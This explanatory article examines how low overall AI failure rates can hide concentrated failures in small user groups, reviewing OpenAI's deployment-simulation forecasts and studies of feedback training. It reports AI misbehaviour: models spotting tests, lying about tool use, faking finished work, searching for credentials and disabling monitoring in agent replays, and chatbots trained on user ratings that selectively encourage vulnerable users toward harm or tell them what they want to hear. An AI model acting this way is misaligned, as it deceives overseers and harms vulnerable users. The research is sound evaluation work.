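# How a low overall AI failure rate can hide high failure rates in small groups of users

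## What does an overall failure rate say, and about whom?

An AI model's failure rate is the fraction of examined uses in which it did something unacceptable. Developers publish such rates for their chatbots, but a low rate doesn't mean that the risk is low for every user. A model that fails in one conversation out of ten thousand might expose everyone to the same small risk, or it might work well for nearly everyone and fail a few people almost every time they use it. Those people might speak a particular language, work in a particular trade, be in the middle of a mental health crisis, or depend on a software tool that few others use.

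### What goes into the fraction

A failure is any output or action that is unacceptable under a stated grading rule. The grader may be a person with a checklist or a second AI model with written instructions. Either way, a stricter rule gives a higher failure rate for the same model.

The unit of counting matters just as much. A failure rate can be per turn (one reply from the model), per conversation or per user. Suppose a model gives five replies in each conversation, and each reply has a 10 in 100,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. Then about 50 in 100,000 conversations contain a failure. If several failures tend to occur in the same conversation, fewer conversations contain one, even though the rate per turn is the same.

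An overall failure rate also depends on whose conversations were counted. The reference distribution is the mix of users and inputs over which the rate is calculated. A slice is a part of that mix with a shared feature, such as all conversations in Welsh or all requests that involve a certain accounting program.

Two published examples show how much these choices can change a failure rate. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a community-centred evaluation project, found failures in 45 of 194 conversations, or about 23%. The most frequent kind, with 15 cases, was a model answering a different question from the one the user had in mind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports rates per 100,000 turns for categories such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Predicting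 model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), uses 10 in 100,000 as its illustrative rate. The 23% rate is about 2,300 times as high, but the gap should not be read as a difference in reliability, because the two projects counted different things, in different units, among different people.

For similar reasons, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* to write "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" where they now often write "probability". A benchmark measures how often a model fails on the benchmark's own prompts. How often real users encounter failures also depends on how often they send similar prompts.

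### From slices to the average, and back

Take N conversations and sort them into slices so that each conversation lands in exactly one. Slice i holds nᵢ conversations, of which kᵢ are failures. The overall failure rate r is the sum of all the kᵢ divided by N. Multiplying and dividing each term by nᵢ gives

r = Σ (kᵢ / N) = Σ (nᵢ / N) × (kᵢ / nᵢ) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the slice share, the fraction of all conversations that belong to slice i, and rᵢ is the slice failure rate, the fraction of that slice's conversations that fail. The overall rate is the sum of each slice's share times its failure rate.

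Suppose 1% of conversations fail at a rate of 0.5% and the other 99% fail at a rate of 0.005%. The small group contributes 0.01 × 0.5% = 0.005% to the overall rate, and the large group contributes 0.99 × 0.005%, or just under 0.005%, so the total is almost exactly 10 failures per 100,000 conversations. The small group's failure rate is a hundred times the large group's, but readers can't tell this from the total. The overall rate also depends on each group's share of conversations, so it can change when the mix of users changes, even if the model stays the same.

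The identity also limits how bad things can be in any one slice. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total: w × r_slice ≤ r. Dividing by w gives the ceiling:

r_slice ≤ r / w, and never more than 100%

*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) defines the same two quantities in the notation of learning theory, as the probability P(g) that a case falls in group g and the average loss L(f | g) of a predictor f within that group. Its groups may overlap. The averaging identity needs groups that do not overlap, because otherwise it would count some failures twice. The ceiling holds for any group, because the failures inside a group cannot outnumber the failures overall.

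For a model with 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, which is 100 failures in a million, the ceiling works out as follows.

| Slice share | Conversations in the slice, per million | Highest possible slice failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100% |

For a group that makes up a tenth of all conversations, as in the top row, a low overall rate guarantees a low failure rate within the group, provided the grader is sound and the group was included in the count. The guarantee weakens in proportion as the group shrinks, and at a share of 0.01% it is gone, because the model could fail these users every time without pushing the overall rate above 10 per 100,000. A group that small can still include many people. According to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家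 that relays a Bloomberg report, ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so 0.01% of them is more than 120,000 people.

A slice reaches its ceiling only if every failure falls inside it, so the ceiling is a maximum, not an estimate of the slice's failure rate. The slice's failure rate divided by its ceiling equals its share of all failures, so a slice at half its ceiling accounts for half of all failures.

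The best-known historical case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from their face, using photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from six countries. Microsoft's program had an overall error rate of 6.3%, but its rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the set, and zero for lighter-skinned men. If every error had involved a darker-skinned woman, the rate for that group would have been 6.3 / 0.213, or about 30%. The actual rate was roughly 70% of that, which means darker-skinned women accounted for roughly 70% of the errors.

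The group in that case made up a fifth of the data, and the average still looked respectable despite its errors. Smaller groups barely change the average. If a model fails everyone at a rate of 10 per 100,000, and its failure rate for a group of 0.1% then rises to 5%, that group's rate is 500 times higher, but the overall rate rises only to about 15 per 100,000. That is an increase by a factor of about 1.5, and the median forecast in OpenAI's own tests of its forecasting method missed the true rate by the same factor. Someone who watched only the overall rate could therefore mistake the whole increase for ordinary forecasting error. A breakdown by group would reveal the problem, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard industry leaderboards rarely report one.

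The ceiling is correct only if the group's share and the failure rate use the same unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. (These are not failure rates, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.) Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 messages. Dividing that rate by the share of users gives a ceiling of about 14%, which is wrong because the failure rate is per message. Dividing by the share of messages gives the correct ceiling for messages with these signs, which is 100%.

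### Two models with the same rate

If two models each have a million users who hold 20 conversations apiece, each model handles 20 million conversations. At 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, each produces 2,000 failures.

In the first model, failures are spread across users because every conversation has the same independent 0.01% risk of failure. A user's chance of at least one failure in 20 conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰, or just under 0.2%. About 2,000 of the million users therefore experience a failure, and only around two of them experience more than one. In the second model, failures are concentrated in 100 users, who experience one in each of their 20 conversations, while no one else experiences any. This also adds up to 2,000 failures.

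For some purposes this makes no difference. For example, a team that has to read and classify every failed transcript has the same amount of work, because the total number of failures is the same.

How failures are distributed matters a great deal for trust. If a model's failures are spread evenly across a million users, each user can take the published rate of 0.01% as a fair forecast of their own experience. But that rate is wrong for every user if the failures are concentrated in 100 people, because those 100 are certain to experience a failure and the other 999,900 face no risk.

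Reporting the percentage of users who have ever experienced a failure makes the comparison even more misleading here. That figure is 0.2% for the spread model and 0.01% for the concentrated one, so the model that fails 100 people every time looks twenty times better. The models differ in the number of failures per user, which neither overall rate shows.

Detection depends on how the developer samples. Single conversations drawn at random contain one failure in ten thousand under either model, so this kind of check cannot tell them apart. Suppose the developer instead draws 10,000 whole users and reads everything they wrote. Under the spread model about 20 of those users will have met a failure. Under the concentrated model there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of the 100 affected users and looks perfect. If it does contain one, the pattern is hard to miss, since all 20 of that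 person's conversations went wrong. (How large such samples need to be is a question of its own.)

Complaints may not reveal the failures that an overall rate hides. Someone with one bad conversation out of 20 can compare it with the good ones, but someone who has had only bad ones may conclude that the product is always like that, or may not notice the failures at all. The evidence on whether users notice failures is not encouraging. In *MonitrLLM*, the researchers could recognize most failures only by reading the transcript alongside the user's own note on how the conversation had turned out. They treated their count for one type of failure as a lower bound because users had not always fully detected the error. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) compared newer models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. The failure rate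 fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible by the paper's standard. Neither study tested whether people whom a model fails repeatedly are more or less likely to complain, so the idea that they may not complain is conjecture.

The distribution of failures also affects compensation. If a company pays a fixed sum per failure, its total bill is the same whether 2,000 people experience one failure each or 100 people experience twenty each. Whether that is fair depends on whether twenty failures harm a person twenty times as much as one, and often they don't. They can do far more harm if the user keeps getting the same wrong answer about a medicine. Someone who gets it in only one of 20 conversations has a good chance of seeing the right answer in another, but someone who gets it every time has no such chance and may act on it with growing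 confidence. Twenty failures can also do less than twenty times the harm if each is a trivial annoyance that the user learns to work around.

A plain failure rate measures none of this, and current safety tests supply little of the missing information. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity. About 68% test single exchanges, in which harm to one person cannot build up.

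### Three kinds of rarity

"It happens once in ten thousand conversations" can describe three quite different situations, and the remedies differ.

The affected users may be rare. For example, a model might fail one group of users whatever they ask, perhaps because it handles their language badly, and that group might account for only one in ten thousand conversations.

A failure may be rare overall because few people ask the question that triggers it, even though anyone who did would get a bad answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on a set of clinical questions called RadSaFE-200 and found an extreme case, in which dangerous errors were concentrated on a few questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them made an error that the study classed as high-risk. The concentration remained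 when the models were given evidence or allowed to retrieve documents, and several questions had high-risk error rates above 60% on average across the different set-ups. Because these are benchmark questions and not a sample of what patients or doctors ask, the results cannot give a failure rate in use. They do show that a failure can depend so heavily on the question that changing the model hardly helps.

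Or the output may be rare. Chatbots normally pick each word with some randomness, so the same question can get 9,999 good answers and one terrible one. Nothing about the user or the question predicts when the terrible answer will come. Of the three situations, only this one produces the evenly spread failures of the first model above.

A tester can tell whether a failure comes from the input or from randomness in the model's output by sending the same input many times. If nearly every attempt fails, the input is the problem, and retrying won't help. If one attempt in thousands fails, the cause is chance, and a second attempt will almost always succeed. To find out whether the user matters, the tester has to keep the request the same and vary who appears to be asking, for example by changing the language, the stated occupation or the signs of distress.

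In practice the categories overlap, mostly because different people ask different kinds of questions. A question about an obscure piece of laboratory equipment is rare in a chatbot's overall traffic but routine for the technician who runs that equipment, and she may encounter the same failure every working day.

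## How do developers estimate a model's failure rate in use, and whose conversations are left out?

To estimate how often a new model will fail its users, a developer needs a sample of what those users ask. Traditional safety tests don't supply one, because their writers invent the prompts or choose ones that earlier models handled badly. Models can also often recognise such tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will look better than its record in use.

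In June 2026, OpenAI described an alternative called deployment simulation. Researchers take real conversations that users had with the current model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these replayed conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, about the same rate as for real conversations.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The procedure has five steps.

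1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in service. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives them a "prefix", and discard everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
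4. An AI grader with fixed instructions checks each reply for every kind of failure on the list. The fraction of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

In the notation of slices, the forecast is

r_forecast = Σ wᵢ(old) × rᵢ(new)

Each slice's share of conversations comes from people who talked to the old model, and its failure rate comes from simulated conversations with the new one. Apart from sampling noise, the forecast will be right if the new model's users ask the same mix of things and the model behaves the same way in the simulation as in the live product.

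Because the researchers draw messages and not people, someone who sends 200 messages a month is 100 times as likely to appear as someone who sends two. That may tilt the sample away from badly served users. People whom the old model kept failing have a reason to give up, and once they leave there are no new messages of theirs to replay. (This is inference. Williams and colleagues did not study who leaves.)

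The simulation also stops after one reply, although some failures become apparent only when the user responds. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, the model supplied code that removed entire rows, and the user wrote back that all their data was gone. Without that message, the error would have been hard to detect. Sheahan looks for such cases by searching real conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, but this works only after people have used the model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

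### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

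The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test because the researchers registered them before seeing the real failure rates. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers worked out after the fact what the method would have forecast.

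In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted in 12 of 13 cases whether a failure would become more or less common with the new model. These were the cases, across three releases, in which the real rate for a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts taken from real traffic, was right in 7 of the 13. With the dishonesty categories included, the simulation was right in 84% of cases with large changes.

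These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because nobody knows before release which categories will change a lot. Without the filter for large changes, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases for disallowed content, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts. Nine of the 13 cases also come from the two releases that the researchers analysed retrospectively.

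A much simpler forecast is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than this for GPT-5.4, and they scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the test did not support their prediction. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of no change hard to improve on. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation had the smaller error in eight.

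A few of the GPT-5.4 results show both sides of this. All figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

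In one case where the method worked well, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation forecast the increase almost exactly.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do a calculation while acting as though it had run a web search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before that release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a steep fall, but the real rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's summary puts the method's largest errors at roughly tenfold. Users who ask for calculations are presumably the most exposed, but the researchers published only the overall rate.

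To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations and compared the simulated failure rate with the real one. Because the users were the same, any gap had to come from the artificial set-up. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated failure rates on old and new conversations to isolate the effect of a change in what users ask. The largest errors came mainly from the set-up. If the set-up had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

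This is encouraging for overall forecasts because it suggests that the mix of conversations changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, or changed in ways that hardly affected the overall failure rate. It is weaker evidence about any one group, because a small enough group can double its share of conversations without visibly changing the overall rate. The mix seems to affect even the overall rate, since failure rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt, the model's standing instructions, could also explain some of that variation.

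The researchers' third prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and their audit found none. That conclusion assumes the audit catches every new type that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this is that the audit retrospectively caught one failure, calculator hacking, which was fairly common. The threshold also applies to traffic as a whole, so a new failure in one of every ten replies to a group with 0.01% of traffic would fall below it.

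OpenAI now uses the method in its release reports. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, the company forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model that July, would break its harassment policy. It skipped the fifth step for its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts, the comparison with real use that shows how accurate a forecast was, because it had since changed the simulation too much for the comparison to be fair.

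### Who is missing from the sample

The 1.3 million conversations are not a random sample of everything people do with OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues left out:

- users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models
- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that users don't want to keep
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organisations
- the API, through which other companies build the models into their own products
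- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with file attachments, which the researchers' software could not process

They say their estimates best represent the traffic that remains after the exclusions. They also studied only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they reply. In notes on its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those cover the vast majority of usage. If that was also true a few months earlier, the study describes a minority of ChatGPT use even before the other exclusions.

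Williams and colleagues don't describe the people behind the excluded conversations, so the groups below are inferred from what each product is for. The Enterprise exclusion probably removes many employees of large organisations, such as banks, law firms and hospital groups. Excluding the API removes everyone who reaches the model through another company's software, such as a patient who uses a clinic's booking assistant and may not know that it involves an OpenAI model. The Codex exclusion mostly affects programmers. Leaving out attachments reduces the amount of work that starts from a file, such as an accountant's spreadsheet, a lawyer's contract or a photograph that a blind user wants described. Temporary Chats and data opt-outs probably attract people with something to keep private, such as therapists, journalists with confidential sources, and people asking about an illness or a violent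 partner.

Few of these groups are missing from the sample completely. If a nurse types a question about a dose into her own ChatGPT account, her conversation may well be included. If she uploads a drug chart through her hospital's Enterprise account, it is excluded both because it contains an upload and because it comes from an Enterprise account. The sample therefore includes fewer nurses than real use does, and the tasks they bring to the model are different. Similarly, specialised software is likely to appear in the sample when a user types a question about an error message, but much less likely to appear when a user uploads a file from it or lets the model operate it through a live connection.

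None of this means that the excluded users fare worse. It means that the published rate puts no limit on how badly they fare. If e is the excluded share of all replies, the true overall rate is

r_all = (1 − e) × r_included + e × r_excluded

Williams and colleagues do not report e. If it were 30%, and the included replies failed at a rate of 10 per 100,000, the rate across all replies could be as low as 7 per 100,000, if the excluded replies never failed, or just over 30%, if they always did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the sample can't rule them out. The ceiling r / w from the previous section doesn't limit the failure rate among excluded replies, because it applies only to groups the developer counted.

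Checking the forecast after release doesn't reveal failures among the excluded users, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the real conversations they checked it against. The forecast could match the measured rate exactly even if the model failed every Enterprise customer who uploaded a spreadsheet.

Even for people who are in the sample, the study contains no results by language, country, age or occupation. Its results are broken down by kind of failure, which is easily mistaken for kind of user. GPT-5.4's measured rate for unsafe help with self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 replies, but those replies include answers to requests for recipes and homework help. The failure rate among people who had mentioned self-harm must be higher, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how many of the replies went to them.

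Privacy protection partly explains the lack of breakdowns by user group. OpenAI removed account identifiers from the conversations before analysing them, which presumably makes it impossible to tell whether 20 failures happened to 20 people or to one. Some breakdowns would still have been feasible, because a conversation's text shows its language and often the user's trade.

### OpenAI's employees as stand-ins for its customers

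For coding agents, OpenAI has tried to fill the gap with conversations from its own staff. Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers, all of which may have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the response the real tool would probably have given. To make these responses more realistic, the researchers gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They then showed another model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real.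 Without these aids, the judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of this approach. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks with Astra and with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at this level of severity or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, an increase that the lower total hides.

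Astra's written reasoning also showed signs that it had identified a possible test in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, Sol, and 0.76% in the original employee traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Excluding those tasks only partly addresses the concern, because a model can identify a possible test without writing that down.

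OpenAI describes these results as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. This matters for people with unusual jobs or tools because the sample covers only people who work at an AI company, and only tasks whose files the researchers could restore. It probably includes many requests about machine-learning code and few about, say, a city government's decades-old payroll system.

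In a 2026 system card, Anthropic also tests for destructive behaviour by resampling transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, an outside commentary, Claude Mythos was less destructive in the Claude Code test than the earlier Opus 4.6. Like OpenAI's Codex results, this finding covers only coding work and can't be generalised to people who use the models for anything else.

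### Borrowing conversations from a public dataset

Researchers outside AI companies can't see users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work on safety at OpenAI, tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a set of a million conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. They then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with their best estimates from real ChatGPT use.

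The old WildChat conversations predicted failure rates better than one might expect. For 95% of the forecasts, the real rate was within 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would be compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. But the real rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so WildChat could still separate common failures from rare ones. The conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although they are older than the behaviour. Across three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations.

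The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps. These categories include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That ratio should be treated with some caution, because they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agentic ones. A few extreme misses probably account for much of the difference. The forecasts were weak for agentic work because the sample contained little of it. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Few people in 2023 were asking a chatbot to operate software.

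The slice formula shows what goes wrong when a tester borrows another population's mix. If the new model behaves the same way in both settings, the error is

Σ (wᵢ(borrowed) − wᵢ(real)) × rᵢ

Each slice of use adds an error to the forecast equal to its failure rate multiplied by the difference between its share of the borrowed conversations and its share of real use. Agentic work is nearly absent from WildChat but more common in current use, so the forecast misses most of its failures. The total error can still be small when the two populations are quite different, because overestimates for some slices can cancel underestimates for others, and because a small slice adds little whatever its failure rate. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of real use and the model fails it 2% of the time, while everyone else contributes 10 failures per 100,000 conversations overall. The real overall rate is 12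 per 100,000. If the borrowed conversations include nobody from that group, the forecast is 10, which testers would consider accurate.

An accurate overall forecast from WildChat is therefore good evidence about common failures in ordinary chat, but it provides almost no evidence that WildChat represents any particular small group. Sheahan and Carroll suspected that people who volunteer their chats for publication might avoid sensitive subjects. The ChatGPT conversations in the study by Williams and colleagues also came only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. People who would refuse both kinds of sharing are missing from both the public and private samples, so agreement between the samples can't show how the model treats them.

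## How can training teach a model to mistreat only a few users?

Some groups get bad answers because a model saw little of their language or trade in training. Training can also cause bad treatment more directly, by rewarding it. The clearest demonstration dates from November 2024 and used models that are small by today's standards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users, 2% of whom would reward it for encouraging them to harm themselves or others. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with the rest. (This is a different paper from the forecasting study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI.)

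The training method was a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers have usually paid annotators to score replies, but clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are free to collect and track what keeps customers happy.

User ratings also let a model learn to exploit the weaknesses of individual raters, which paid annotation mostly doesn't. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share on average. But a user who rates a reply also wrote the message it answers, and that message may reveal a good deal about the user.

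### Training on simulated approval

The main experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through safety training. In a setting called therapy-talk, it played a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as gambling, drinking or violent impulses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a profile for each user and a message asking for help. The profile gave the user's name, age, job, history and some character traits. The chatbot saw the profile along with the message, as though it had kept notes from earlier sessions.

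The researchers called a user "gameable" if the model could win that user's approval by behaving harmfully. Gameable users' traits implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users' traits implied that they made their own decisions. The two groups also rated replies differently; for example, a gameable user who wanted to gamble gave high ratings to a chatbot that supported the idea.

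A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the ratings, from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same question. Then they collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

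When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none of it in therapy-talk. In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then returned to therapy-talk and made most of the users non-gameable. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to single them out, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as their share fell.

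In one comparison, from a version with 10% gameable users, the chatbot responded differently to the same message depending on the notes about the user. A restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take the drug. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it planned a reply about the dangers of relapse and other ways to manage stress.

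Targeting was probably easier to learn in this experiment than it would be in a product, because the researchers simulated the users, put cues in their descriptions, and wrote the instructions that their ratings followed. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the 2% result is for Llama-3-8B. Williams, Carroll and colleagues say that a trial with real users would have been costly and ethically difficult. They argue that the simulation doesn't have to describe most people, because the same incentive exists if a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies.

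### Why selective harm earns more reward

Like the overall failure rate, the average reward in training is an average across groups, weighted by each group's share. If the model can tell the groups apart, it can maximize this average by giving each group the reply that gets the highest reward from that group. A group's share affects how much it counts toward the average, but not which reply gets the highest reward from it.

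Suppose gameable users rate encouragement at 9 and honest advice at 3, while everyone else rates encouragement at 2 and honest advice at 8. These numbers are invented. With gameable users at 2%, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

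Let w be the gameable users' share of all users. Let a be the extra reward they give for encouragement over honest advice, and let b be the extra reward other users give for honest advice over encouragement. The selective policy earns w × a more than honesty with everyone and (1 − w) × b more than encouraging everyone. Both amounts are positive if a and b are positive and both groups exist. Encouraging everyone at random some of the time also earns less than the selective policy, because its average reward falls between those of the two uniform policies.

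If only one in 10,000 users is gameable, the selective policy's advantage over honesty in this example falls from 0.12 points to 0.0006. The policy still scores higher than honesty, but the model gets far fewer chances to learn it. A random draw of 160 users contains about three gameable ones if their share is 2%, and usually none if it is 0.01%. The training method also matters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that KTO, as used in the 2024 experiment, picked the conversations with the most extreme ratings from a large pool. Even a rare harmful reply could therefore enter the training data if its rating was high enough.

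The argument identifies the policy with the highest reward. A real training run may end before the model finds that policy, or may include other rewards that penalise it. The argument also assumes that a is positive, meaning that no honest reply can please gameable users as much as encouragement does. This isn't always true. Eshuijs and colleagues write that the reward permits harmful behaviour but does not force it. They found that some models earned high ratings from gameable users with fairly safe replies, and that asking the user questions raised ratings in therapy-talk.

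### How well must the model recognise the group?

So far the model has known exactly who is gameable. If it has only a hint, encouragement pays when

q × a > (1 − q) × b

where q is the probability that this user is gameable, given the hint. In the example above, a and b are both 6, so q must exceed 50%.

Suppose 90% of gameable users use a certain phrase, and so do 10% of other users. If half of all users are gameable, then 90% of the people who use the phrase are gameable, and targeting them increases reward. If only 2% of all users are gameable, the figure drops to about 16%, and targeting them reduces reward. When the model recognizes gameable users imperfectly, a smaller group therefore requires a more reliable cue for targeting to increase reward.

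Williams, Carroll and colleagues varied the cues in follow-up experiments in which half the users were gameable:

- When they removed the notes but left fairly clear differences in how users wrote, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- When the messages were hard to tell apart, it struggled to separate the groups after one message but managed with two.
- When both kinds of user started with identical messages, it had to work out the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.
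- When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it again learned faster than it had from descriptions of gullible people.

The researchers suggest an explanation for the last result, which is surprising. A safety-trained model may take extra care with users described as gullible, so it learns more slowly that harmful replies earn more reward. Mentioning a user's favourite colour doesn't prompt this extra care.

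If the model can't recognise the group, it has to treat everyone alike. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied this case by training a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with simulated users who wanted emotional support. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from zero to 50%, then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

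For every additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, the model became three to four points more likely to tell at-fault posters that they were in the right. Asking for honesty did not measurably protect posters. In the runs where about a quarter or half of the users were validation-seekers, wrongful endorsements rose by 11 points for posters who asked the model to say if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request. When the training data stated each user's goal, the model mostly limited wrongful endorsements to posters who said they wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely than the original model to endorse at-fault posters with other goals.

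Zhang and colleagues found that the model rarely tried challenging users during training, so it seldom learned from the ratings that some would have preferred a challenge. This helps explain how a minority of validation-seekers could change how the model treated everyone. In the inequality above, rarely challenging users has the same effect as a small b, so training can favor encouragement even when q is low.

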